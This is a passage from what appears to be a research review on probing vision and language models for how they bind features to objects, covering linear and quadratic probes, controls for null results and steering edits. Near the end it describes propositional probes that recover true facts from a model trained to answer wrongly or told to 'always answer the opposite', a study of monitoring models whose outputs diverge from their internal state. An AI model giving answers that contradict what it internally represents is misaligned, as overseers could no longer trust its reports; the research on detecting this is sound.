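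Their search experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors detected with over 80 percent accuracy whether a single red sphere was present among up to 35 green spheres and red cubes. But the number of spheres equals the number of green objects when the red sphere is absent, and exceeds it by one when the red sphere is present. A linear classifier could therefore detect the red sphere from precise counts of each feature, without any information about which colors and shapes were paired.

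Koishigarina and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that CLIP encodes which attributes belong to which objects. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and multiplied each caption vector by a matrix trained on right and wrong captions. Accuracy at matching images with captions rose from 58 to 95 percent on held-out scenes of three-dimensional shapes. On a test of attributes in photographs, it rose only from 63 to 69 percent, though retraining all of CLIP's weights reached just 71 percent. CLIP's image and caption vectors had encoded the pairings in different forms, so comparing the vectors directly failed to detect them.

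### What the linear probes read

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined why linear probes work on CLIP. To get a vector for "red cube", they averaged CLIP's vectors for all scenes that contain a red cube. The sum of two such object vectors came close to CLIP's vector for a scene with both objects. These sums accounted for at least 90 percent of the variance among caption vectors. For image vectors, the figure was 75 to 84 percent, depending on the scenes and on whether the averages took the object's position into account.

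Each object vector is roughly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. If these sums were exact, the object vectors would add up to the same total however the colours and shapes were paired, so the information about pairing must be in the part of the object vectors that the sums leave out. In one set of images of coloured animals, separate features accounted for 71 percent of the variance and whole objects for 84 percent.

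Uselis and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting each part from the image vectors in turn. Without the feature vectors, the accuracy of linear probes for single features fell from 94 to 5 percent, but the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell only from 96 to 85 percent. Without the object vectors, both accuracies fell to 2 percent or less. CLIP thus gives each combination its own component, which a linear probe can read directly, as with the code 2cs.

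These components are harder to separate when objects share features. Uselis and colleagues edited scene vectors by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. For one set of three-dimensional shapes, the result was closest to the vector of the intended scene in almost every case when the two objects in the scene had nothing in common, but in only 38 percent of cases when they shared a colour or a shape.

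Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP's binding function, the rule that maps the features of a scene's objects to CLIP's vector for the scene. They trained small networks to predict the vectors from lists of features, then tested them on scenes made only of combinations that were not in the training data. Once training included more than 30 percent of the combinations, the predicted vectors contained the right features over 80 percent of the time. They contained the right objects at most about 20 percent of the time. Matching seems to fail because CLIP learned much of each combination's vector separately, so its two encoders have no common rule that would keep them in agreement about a new combination.

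This is also a null result, and it depends on the networks' failure to learn the rule. Two methods based on decision trees did no better, which gives the result some support. However, there were few examples to learn from, with 24 kinds of object in the sets of shapes and 96 in the set of animals.

A model that condenses a scene into one vector can avoid this failure. Uselis and colleagues trained their own pairs of encoders on artificial scenes with up to two objects. With enough variety in training, the encoders recognised objects with combinations of features they had never seen. With 400 possible objects, they needed to train on about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects in training increased from 30 to 40 percent.

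Small networks could easily learn these models' binding functions. The formula that best described these functions is the sum of the feature vectors plus an entry-by-entry product of feature vectors. Across about 500 models, those that fitted this formula better also generalised better. When applied to CLIP and DINOv2, the same formula recovered the features but almost none of the objects.

### Two objects and eighteen

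A linear probe reads nearly every pairing from CLIP's vector for a scene, but under 1 percent of the pairing information from DINOv2's summary token. The difference between the encoders explains little of this gap. In Uselis and colleagues' two-object scenes of simple shapes, linear probes recognised whole objects from a smaller DINOv2 model with 92 to 97 percent accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared the encoders on the same scenes of up to 24 objects, using the summary token and the average of the spatial tokens. Of the binding information beyond the features themselves, they could read 41.8 percent from DINOv2, 47.7 percent from CLIP, and 56.4 percent from a version of CLIP that takes larger images.

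The number of objects and what the probes have to predict differ much more. If a scene has two objects with known and distinct features, the pairing carries one bit of information. In the scenes with 18 objects, it carries 32.9 bits. The probe for those scenes also has to classify every possible object, while Koishigarina and colleagues' probes predict one attribute of one object. The accuracy of their linear probes on CLIP's image vectors also fell with load, from about 90 percent with two objects to about 60 percent with many, while accuracy for captions stayed above 80 percent. This drop would be expected if each object's component of the vector is small and the other objects' components add noise to it.

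Small sets of scenes also favour linear probes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a rich nonlinear function with enough outputs, even a random one, makes almost any smooth target linearly readable. The vectors of one CLIP model have 512 entries, and Uselis and colleagues' scenes of simple shapes contain only 576 combinations of two objects. On one of their sets of images, linear probes on an untrained CLIP image encoder recognised whole objects 71 percent of the time. Success on two objects therefore does not mean that training has organised the pairings into a linear code that will still work as objects are added.

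Huang and colleagues found products of colour and shape in DINOv2's summary token, while Uselis and colleagues' product formula failed on DINOv2. Both results can hold, because a model can contain readable products for familiar combinations without a general rule for making new ones. Huang and colleagues tested new scenes made of familiar objects, and their probe only had to read information from the vector. The product formula had to predict the whole vector for unseen objects.

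Running linear and quadratic probes on the same encoder and target at every load from 2 to 18 objects could settle how much of the effect of load is due to the form in which the encoder represents the pairings. If only the linear probe's performance declined, the pairings would still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

### A token that cannot contain the answer

A probe for an attribute can also fail because it reads the wrong token. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that in "Bob: cook", the activation at the name can hold an address but not the chore. In that case, a probe for the chore at that token cannot find the pairing, even in a model with perfect recall.

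Such a probe can slightly beat chance without any binding. If a list contains eight different chores from a pool of 25, seven have already appeared by the time the model reaches the last name, so guessing among the remaining 18 is right 5.6 percent of the time instead of the 4 percent expected by chance.

In other cases, a token's activation could encode the attribute but does not. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that first list coloured shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle", and then assign an item to each shape. The question gives a colour and asks for the matching item. "Red" comes before "circle", so the activation at "circle" could hold the colour. The model learned to answer perfectly with up to eight shapes, yet probes could not decode the colour from the shape's token in any layer.

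Blocking attention between particular tokens revealed how the model managed without it:

- The word "red" in the question finds "red" in the first list and copies its place, for example first.
- The word "circle" in the second list finds "circle" in the first list and copies its place too. The item next to it then takes over this place.
- The last token looks for the item with the same place as the colour in the question.

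Probes could read the places at each of these steps. Red and circle are paired by sharing the same place, and no single token represents "red circle" as a unit. A researcher who probed only the shape's token for the colour would miss a mechanism that works perfectly on lists of this length.

The null result was still informative about the mechanism. Accuracy averaged 37.2 percent on lists of more than eight shapes, because the model had not been trained on the later positions. Buzeta and colleagues then continued the training with images in place of the first list, and later returned to text. After this, the model copied the colour to the shape's token, where probes could detect it, or used the shape in a similar way. Accuracy on the longer lists rose to 69.5 percent, although no training stage had used more than eight objects.

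Buzeta and colleagues report a similar contrast between Qwen language models and the vision-language models built from them. Colour is easier to read at the shape's token in the vision-language models, and Buzeta and colleagues take the lower readings in the text-only models as confirmation that those models rely on position. Their own interventions make this doubtful because, in the test from *Mixing Mechanisms*, even the text-only models gave 1.2 to 1.8 times as many answers based on content as on position. However, those interventions used a different task, and tracing the circuits by blocking attention required too much compute in models of this size, so the probes alone do not establish which mechanism the models use.

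### Targets that are relations

Some properties belong to a pair of tokens rather than to either token alone, such as whether two image patches are part of the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether this property can be decoded from the activations at the two patches. A model that can group patches this way could collect the features of one object and keep them apart from those of another, although the grouping does not itself pair a colour with a shape.

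As in the worked example, if each patch carried a label of +1 or −1 for its object, two patches would belong to the same object when the product of their labels is +1. Li and colleagues' linear probe cannot express this rule because it adds a score for one patch to a score for the other. Their quadratic probe multiplies the two activations, and it was clearly more accurate from the middle layers onwards. It also did better than a probe that first assigns each patch to an object and then compares the assignments.

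Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. The quadratic probe's best accuracy was 90.2 percent for DINOv2-Large, 82.9 percent for CLIP and 76.3 percent for MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Because all three have similar architectures, Li and colleagues attribute the differences to what the encoders learned in training. Removing the same-object signal from the activations worsened performance on later tasks, which is evidence that the model uses it.

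The measured strength of the binding signal depends on which patches the experimenter picks. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured the signal at different distances between patches within objects of similar size. For the largest objects in DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the probe's average probability for "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than three steps apart to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 steps apart. The decline appeared with all three kinds of probe that Singal tried, ranging from 0.19 to 0.44. A test made up of distant patches could therefore find almost no signal in a model that groups nearby patches well.

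A test made up of easy pairs would mislead in the other direction, by overstating binding. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, so it partly relies on an object's class rather than its individual identity. Same-class pairs matter most for binding because conjunction errors tend to involve similar objects.

Singal also found almost no signal in MAE, with a score of 0.54 where guessing gives 0.5, but tested only one layer with one probe. In Li and colleagues' study, the best layer for MAE was near the start of the network, while the best layers for DINOv2-Large and CLIP were in the later half. A negative result from one layer is therefore weak evidence that an encoder lacks the information.

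### Checks on a claim of absence

A linear probe may fail only because the information has a nonlinear form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses. Detecting pairings takes at least a quadratic probe, or an attention-based one if the tokens could hold different objects. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a probe able to approximate any function can succeed through its own power rather than because of what the model represents. One safeguard is a control task, in which the probe learns arbitrary labels from the same activations. If it learns them almost as well as the real labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents the information. When a probe finds nothing, however, its power makes the result stronger evidence of absence, provided that it had enough training data.

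A full quadratic probe on an activation with 1,000 entries has about half a million distinct weights, and a few hundred training trials are too few to determine them. The size of the test set also matters. Suppose a probe chooses among eight words, so guessing is right 12.5 percent of the time, and the test has 200 trials. A score must reach about 17 percent to be clearly above guessing, and a probe whose true accuracy is 16 percent will usually score lower than that. For the test to detect a probe four times out of five, the probe's true accuracy must be 19 or 20 percent, or about 15 percent with 2,000 trials. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind for linear probes and treats null results as meaningful only for signals that the data could have revealed.

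Even with a large enough sample, a failed probe may not show whether the information is absent. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a search in a language model's activations for the state that the model had not chosen. The model had passed a competence test on the task, and the sample of 293 trial pairs met a size fixed in advance, but the probe stayed near chance. Either the information was not accessible in those activations or the probe could not read it. The competence test could not distinguish between these explanations because it checked only the model.

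A positive control tests whether the probe could have detected binding if it were present. The experimenter can add a known signal to the activations, such as a small vector multiplied by cs, and measure how strong it must be for the probe to detect it. If the probe can't find a planted pairing, its failure to find a natural one is not evidence that the pairing is absent. Reading colour and shape separately from the same activations is not a substitute for this control, because a linear probe can read colour c and shape s perfectly and still fail to read their product.

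The test inputs also have to isolate the relation. *The Binding Problem in Vision Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues) proposes pairs of images with exactly the same features in different combinations. A probe that reads only the features performs at chance on these pairs, so any success must come from how the features are combined, and a null result cannot be due to a feature that was hard to see in only one of the images.

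A null result at one token or layer applies only to that site. Huang and colleagues prove that a network's processing cannot add binding information that its input lacks. If the full set of tokens in a late layer contains this information, every earlier layer must have contained it too. Later layers can lose it, however, so when a probe finds no binding in the last layer, earlier layers may still have contained pairings that the model could have used.

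Finally, an intervention can test for binding without assuming how it is encoded. Copying a site's activation from one run into another with the opposite pairing transfers everything the activation contains, whether or not it is encoded linearly. If the answer switches to the other pairing, the site held the pairing or an address that leads to it, even if the probe found no binding. Ravulapalli and Chadha add that the intervention should change the answer about one entity without changing the answers about the others.

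An intervention can also test an address directly. Li and Webb used half of the entities to compute one average vector for questions about the first pair and another for questions about the second, then swapped the two vectors in questions about the other half. Because the test names were new, a vector that encoded only a familiar name could not have made the model switch to the other entity's attribute.

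If an edit does not change the answer, the pairing may still be at the site without affecting the output. Ravulapalli and colleagues could often read the right pairing on trials that a model got wrong. An edit can also be too narrow. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting the single direction a probe had found did not remove the information from pretrained models, so a small effect from such a deletion reflects how little the edit removed.

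## When a probe reads the right binding and the model answers wrongly

When a model gives the wrong attribute, a probe can sometimes read the right one from the same run. Such cases are more direct evidence of an access failure than recall is, because recall depends only on the product of storage and access. Ravulapalli and colleagues looked for them in 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, using the eight-pair task from the first section. In that task, a linear probe reads the action word from the activation at the last token of the question.

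After choosing the layer, they refitted the probe on the 400 trials used so far and scored it on the trials among the remaining 200 that the model had answered wrongly.

On these wrong answers, the probe was right 32 percent of the time on average across 14 models, 19.6 points above the present-set baseline of 12.5 percent (95 percent interval 10.1 to 29.6 points). The median was 29 percent, and individual models ranged from 8 percent for Pythia-410M to 65 percent for OPT-1.3B. Ravulapalli and colleagues left out Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which made only about 4 and 11 mistakes in 200 trials.

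### Changing only the question

A probe could beat this baseline without reading any binding. If a model fails mostly on pairs late in the list, for example, a probe that favours late words will do better than 12.5 percent on the questions the model answers wrongly.

To test for this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about each of its eight nouns in turn. A probe that reads only which words are present, or which came last, gives the same answer to all eight questions and is right once, whereas a probe that reads the binding changes its answer with the question. The probes beat the baseline in 15 of the 16 models, by 37.1 points on average over all 16. The exception was Pythia-410M, whose wrong answers had also shown no readable binding.

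This control includes questions that the model answers correctly, but for some models those questions alone cannot account for the probe's average accuracy. Pythia-1.4B answers 26 percent of questions correctly, while its probe is right on 71 percent of the control questions. Even if the probe is right every time the model is, it must also be right on at least 61 percent of the questions the model gets wrong. The same calculation gives a minimum of 47 percent for OPT-1.3B and 46 percent for Pythia-2.8B. It gives no minimum above zero for Qwen2.5-7B, whose probe is less accurate than the model.

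A second implementation used four pairs and no filler. In eight models, the probe read the right binding on 47 to 80 percent of the questions the model answered wrongly, compared with a baseline of 25 percent.

### What a median of 29 percent allows

Suppose the right pairing is fully readable in a share r of a model's wrong answers, and the probe guesses among the eight words in the rest. Its accuracy is then

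r + (1 − r)/8.

For the median model, the probe's accuracy of 0.29 gives r = 0.19, so about four in five wrong answers have no readable binding. About a third of the probe's correct readings would be lucky guesses. For OPT-1.3B, r is 0.60.

The same average could also come from a weak trace of the right word in every wrong answer, which the probe picks up 29 percent of the time, so it can't show that any single trial was an access failure. Disagreement between the probe and the model still helps flag wrong answers. A score based on it separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 AUROC, but not measurably better than the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. The probe may also be wrong on the trials that the score flags.

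The model may have stored the pairing even in the cases where the probe could not read it. The final probe had only about 16 training examples for each of the 25 words, and it read only one token. The pairing could be intact at the list tokens but not have reached the question. That would be an access failure rather than a storage failure, and this probe cannot detect it.

### Does the probe work out the answer itself?

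An activation could contain an address, such as "third pair", and separately the eight words in order. Together these would determine the answer, but a linear probe could not use the address to select a word, for the same reason that it could not multiply colour by shape in the previous section. A successful linear probe therefore suggests that the model has already done most of the work of selecting the word.

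A linear probe can amplify a weak preference for the right word. Suppose attention brings a mixture of all eight words to the last token, with a weight of 0.16 on the right word and 0.12 on each of the others. A slight bias in the model's output towards the first word in the list could then make its answer wrong. A probe trained on the right answers learns to ignore that bias, so it can be right where the model is wrong.

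Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an extreme example with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −1 when 1 is correct and −2 when it is not. The model therefore always answers 0, while a probe of its activations could give the right answer every time the model is wrong. But anyone who knows this pattern can also work out the right answer from the scores, so no information about it was lost between the activations and the scores.

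A probe should therefore be compared with the model's scores as well as its final answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) includes the margin between a model's scores among the controls a probe has to beat. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the final activations of Pythia-1.4B and another on its scores for the 25 words, then tested both on prompts with new wording. On the fully trained model's 193 wrong answers, they found no detectable difference in accuracy between the two. However, the decoders were right only 14 and 18 percent of the time, close to the 16.7 percent present-set baseline for a six-word list, so the comparison provides little evidence about where information is lost.

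In another, more informative test, they had six models track the value of a variable through a Python program. When a model got the value wrong, a probe recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the present-set baseline, but it never did better than the model's own scores.

The activation may also contain the inputs to an answer but not the answer itself. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports this for addition, where a model has to recall two numbers and add them. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually about as readable as when it answered correctly, but the sum appeared among the top decoded numbers 10 to 16 times less often. Such errors come from a failed computation, which a probe for the two numbers alone would not detect.

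Ravulapalli and Chadha wrote *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* and co-wrote *Legible Failures*, so the two papers' results on training do not independently confirm each other. A separate group (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. They gave models texts that assign values to two keys, with filler after each assignment, and asked for the first key's value. When Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong value after 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe recovered the right one 74 percent of the time.

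Karim and colleagues compare the probe's accuracy with a chance level of 2 percent, but each text contains only two values, so guessing between them would be right 50 percent of the time. A probe could also succeed without any binding by always reading the first value. Changing only the question would test for this. Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct pair near the question, which, with 1,024 tokens of filler, raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The repetition supplies the answer again, so this result doesn't show that the model still had it.

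### Pushing the activation towards the probe's reading

Ravulapalli and colleagues next tested whether the probe's reading could correct the model. For each action word, they averaged the activations from training trials in which that word was the right answer. On a new trial, let e be the word the model was about to give and c the word the probe read, with averages μ_e and μ_c. They changed the activation h at the last token of the question to

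h′ = h + 0.5 ‖h‖ (μ_c − μ_e)/‖μ_c − μ_e‖

and ran the remaining layers. The push is half as long as the activation itself, and there is no push when the probe and the model agree. The method does not use the correct answer to the new trial.

These trials had six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler, and only the six words present counted as possible answers. As controls, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed equally far in a random direction, or towards the correct word (the "gold target") instead of the probe's word. All figures in the table are percentages.

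| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired, probe's word | Errors repaired, random direction | Errors repaired, correct word | Right answers kept, probe's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 67 | 8 | 94 | 93 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 | 69.3 | 65 | 7 | 88 | 79 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 63 | 3 | 96 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 29 | 6 | 54 | 79 |
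| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 31 | 5 | 94 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 86 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 90.7 | 38 | 4 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 52 | 18 | 100 | 94 |

The edit raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points (95 percent interval: 6.6 to 28.0). Pushes in random directions repaired far fewer errors, so the direction matters. But the edit also makes right answers wrong when the probe misreads the binding. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, repaired errors added about 21 points of accuracy, while newly wrong answers removed about 12.

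The push towards the correct word shows how well an edit at this layer could work with a perfect probe. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it repaired 94 percent of errors, so the main limit was the probe. In DeepSeek-Coder it repaired only 18 percent, so even a perfect probe would have helped little.

The repairs are good evidence that the later layers respond to this direction. They are weaker evidence that the model had selected the right word, because the edit writes the probe's word into the activation. A similar edit at the last layer, aimed at the correct word, repaired 99 to 100 percent of errors in every model. An edit can therefore produce the right answer whether or not the model had selected it, as long as the experimenter or the probe supplies the word.

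Ravulapalli and colleagues also inserted the probe's reading into the prompt, just before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models, while inserting a wrong pair lowered it. DeepSeek-Coder gained the most, rising from 28 to 69 percent. That gain is hard to reconcile with the main test, where the probe read the right binding in only 14 percent of the trials that model answered wrongly. The researchers did not keep the trial-by-trial records that might explain the difference.

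### Where reading or steering fails

The steering result depends on choosing the layer and strength for each model. In the second implementation, which used a fixed site, steering towards the probe's word repaired 25 to 59 percent of errors in four Pythia models but at most 19 percent in four other models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. In those other four, steering towards the correct word repaired only 13 to 38 percent, so the low repair rates were due more to the site of the edit than to the probe.

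The probe itself failed on two variants of the task. In one, a later instruction overwrites a pair, and in the other, a pair applies only within a marked part of the text. In both, probe accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's wrong answers was close to the present-set baseline. Stating the overwriting rule in the prompt did not help.

Ravulapalli and Chadha had similar trouble with objects that move between boxes. Their probe read an object's original place with 54 to 87 percent accuracy but its current place with at most 29 percent. But Tang and colleagues could read the contents of the queried box from CodeLlama-13B by training a separate probe for each object, so the low accuracy may result from the choice of probe.

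*Legible Failures* also cites two studies in which steering did little or nothing. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on trivia questions. They trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong, then pushed the activation along the direction that separated wrong answers from right ones. They tried six strengths, and none corrected any wrong answers.

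This direction is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any particular answer. If a model doesn't know who wrote a novel, a general push towards "correct" cannot supply the name. In the binding task, the push is towards a specific word in the prompt. Roy and colleagues also note that their pushes, which they applied at one layer and one token, may have been badly calibrated.

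*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 400 medical cases, 144 of which required urgent action. A linear probe of Qwen2.5-7B separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers identified only 65 of the urgent cases, or 45 percent. The best of four steering methods corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Two other methods, which changed individual concepts or features inside the models, did no better than random changes.

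The gap between the probe and the model is smaller than these figures suggest. The 45 percent comes from a keyword search that missed some valid warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor, and a better search raised it to 73 percent. AUROC also measures how well a probe ranks cases, so it can't be compared directly with the share of urgent cases caught. But the low success of steering shows that experimenters can't always use a distinction a probe can read to control the answer, as the plain probes for coloured shapes in images also showed.

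### Readability, output and steering over training

Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked how readability and recall change during training, using the saved versions that developers of some open models release. The table gives percentages for Pythia-1.4B with six pairs. The three rows on repairs come from separate runs.

| Measure | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that are right | 18 | 20 | 32 |
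| Probe right on the model's errors | 23 | 23 | 83 |
| Errors repaired, correct word | 3 | 80 | 89 |
| Errors repaired, probe's word | 1 | 19 | 64 |
| Errors repaired, random direction | 2 | 4 | 8 |

By step 8,000, a push towards the correct word already worked well, but the probe's accuracy was only slightly above the 17 percent baseline. The probe-guided push lowered overall accuracy at that step from 25.5 to 23.8 percent. The probe's accuracy later rose to 51 percent at step 32,000 and 83 percent at the end, while the model's own accuracy rose much less. The growing benefit of the probe-guided push in this model therefore probably comes mostly from better readings. In Pythia-6.9B, the response to a push towards the correct word also developed gradually, from 13 to 46 to 87 percent, so whether this response develops before the binding becomes readable may depend on the model. In Pythia-410M,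 the binding never became readable.

In many of the late errors, the model was not close to giving the right word. The probe was right on 225 of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B's 272 errors, and in 147 of those 225, the model gave the right word a probability of less than one in six.

For this one model, estimates of how often a probe reads the right binding when the model answers wrongly vary widely. The probe was right on 64 percent of the model's errors in *Legible Failures*, 83 percent in these runs and 95 percent in another implementation, but the decoder trained on the final activation and tested on new wording was right on only 14 percent. The share of errors that look like access failures therefore depends heavily on the layer, the probe and the prompts.

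Later training can improve or worsen both a model's recall of bindings and a probe's ability to read them. When OLMo-2-7B was trained on examples of following instructions, its errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials and probe accuracy rose from 79 to 95 percent. But during 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, a related model's recall of ten pairs fell from 59 to 51 percent. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell from 86 to 71 percent, while that of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 79 percent. A probe fitted only once can therefore make the binding look less readable than it is.

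### Probes that compare tokens

The probes above read the answer at the end of the question. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead read bindings from the text itself, before any question. Each text describes two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Simple probes first find the tokens that represent names and attributes. A similarity measure then compares the activations at these tokens and assigns each attribute to the name it matches best.

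To build the measure, Feng and colleagues moved the binding vectors of two name-attribute pairs in a text to their midpoint, which left the model guessing between the two attributes. They then looked for small changes x at a name and y at an attribute that together restored the right answers. If F(x, y) is the average probability of a right answer, its second derivative with respect to x and y is a matrix that scores how well any two directions match. The top 50 of 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap bindings between people.

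This method largely avoids the risk that the probe does the binding itself, because it does not learn the pairings from labelled examples. It scores two tokens as bound when the model treats the corresponding changes as a match. In Tulu-2-13B, it recovered all six facts in 97 percent of simple texts. It recovered all six in only 55 percent of texts rewritten as stories, compared with 93 percent when Feng and colleagues asked the model directly.

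The probes were more accurate than the model's answers when something other than the text pushed the model towards wrong answers. When simple texts began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model answered every question correctly in only 7 percent of cases, while the probes recovered every fact in 98 percent. A model that follows this instruction has not mixed anything up, so these wrong answers are not binding failures.

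Feng and colleagues also trained the model to answer wrongly about Spanish texts. None of its answers then matched the facts, but the probe's list of facts still overlapped with the true list by 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly five correct facts out of six, so most pairings were still present in the model's activations. Before this training, the same procedure with a random subspace scored 0.29.

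In texts that gave people's genders and jobs, gender stereotypes affected the model's answers and, to a lesser extent, the probe's readings. Some of the model's errors must therefore arise when it binds a person to a gender, before it answers any question.

These tests used only two people at a time. With three, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, but swapping their activations within the 50 dimensions still exchanged their attributes. The method would need a cleaner measure before it could show whether pairings remain intact in the text at loads where models start to make conjunction errors.
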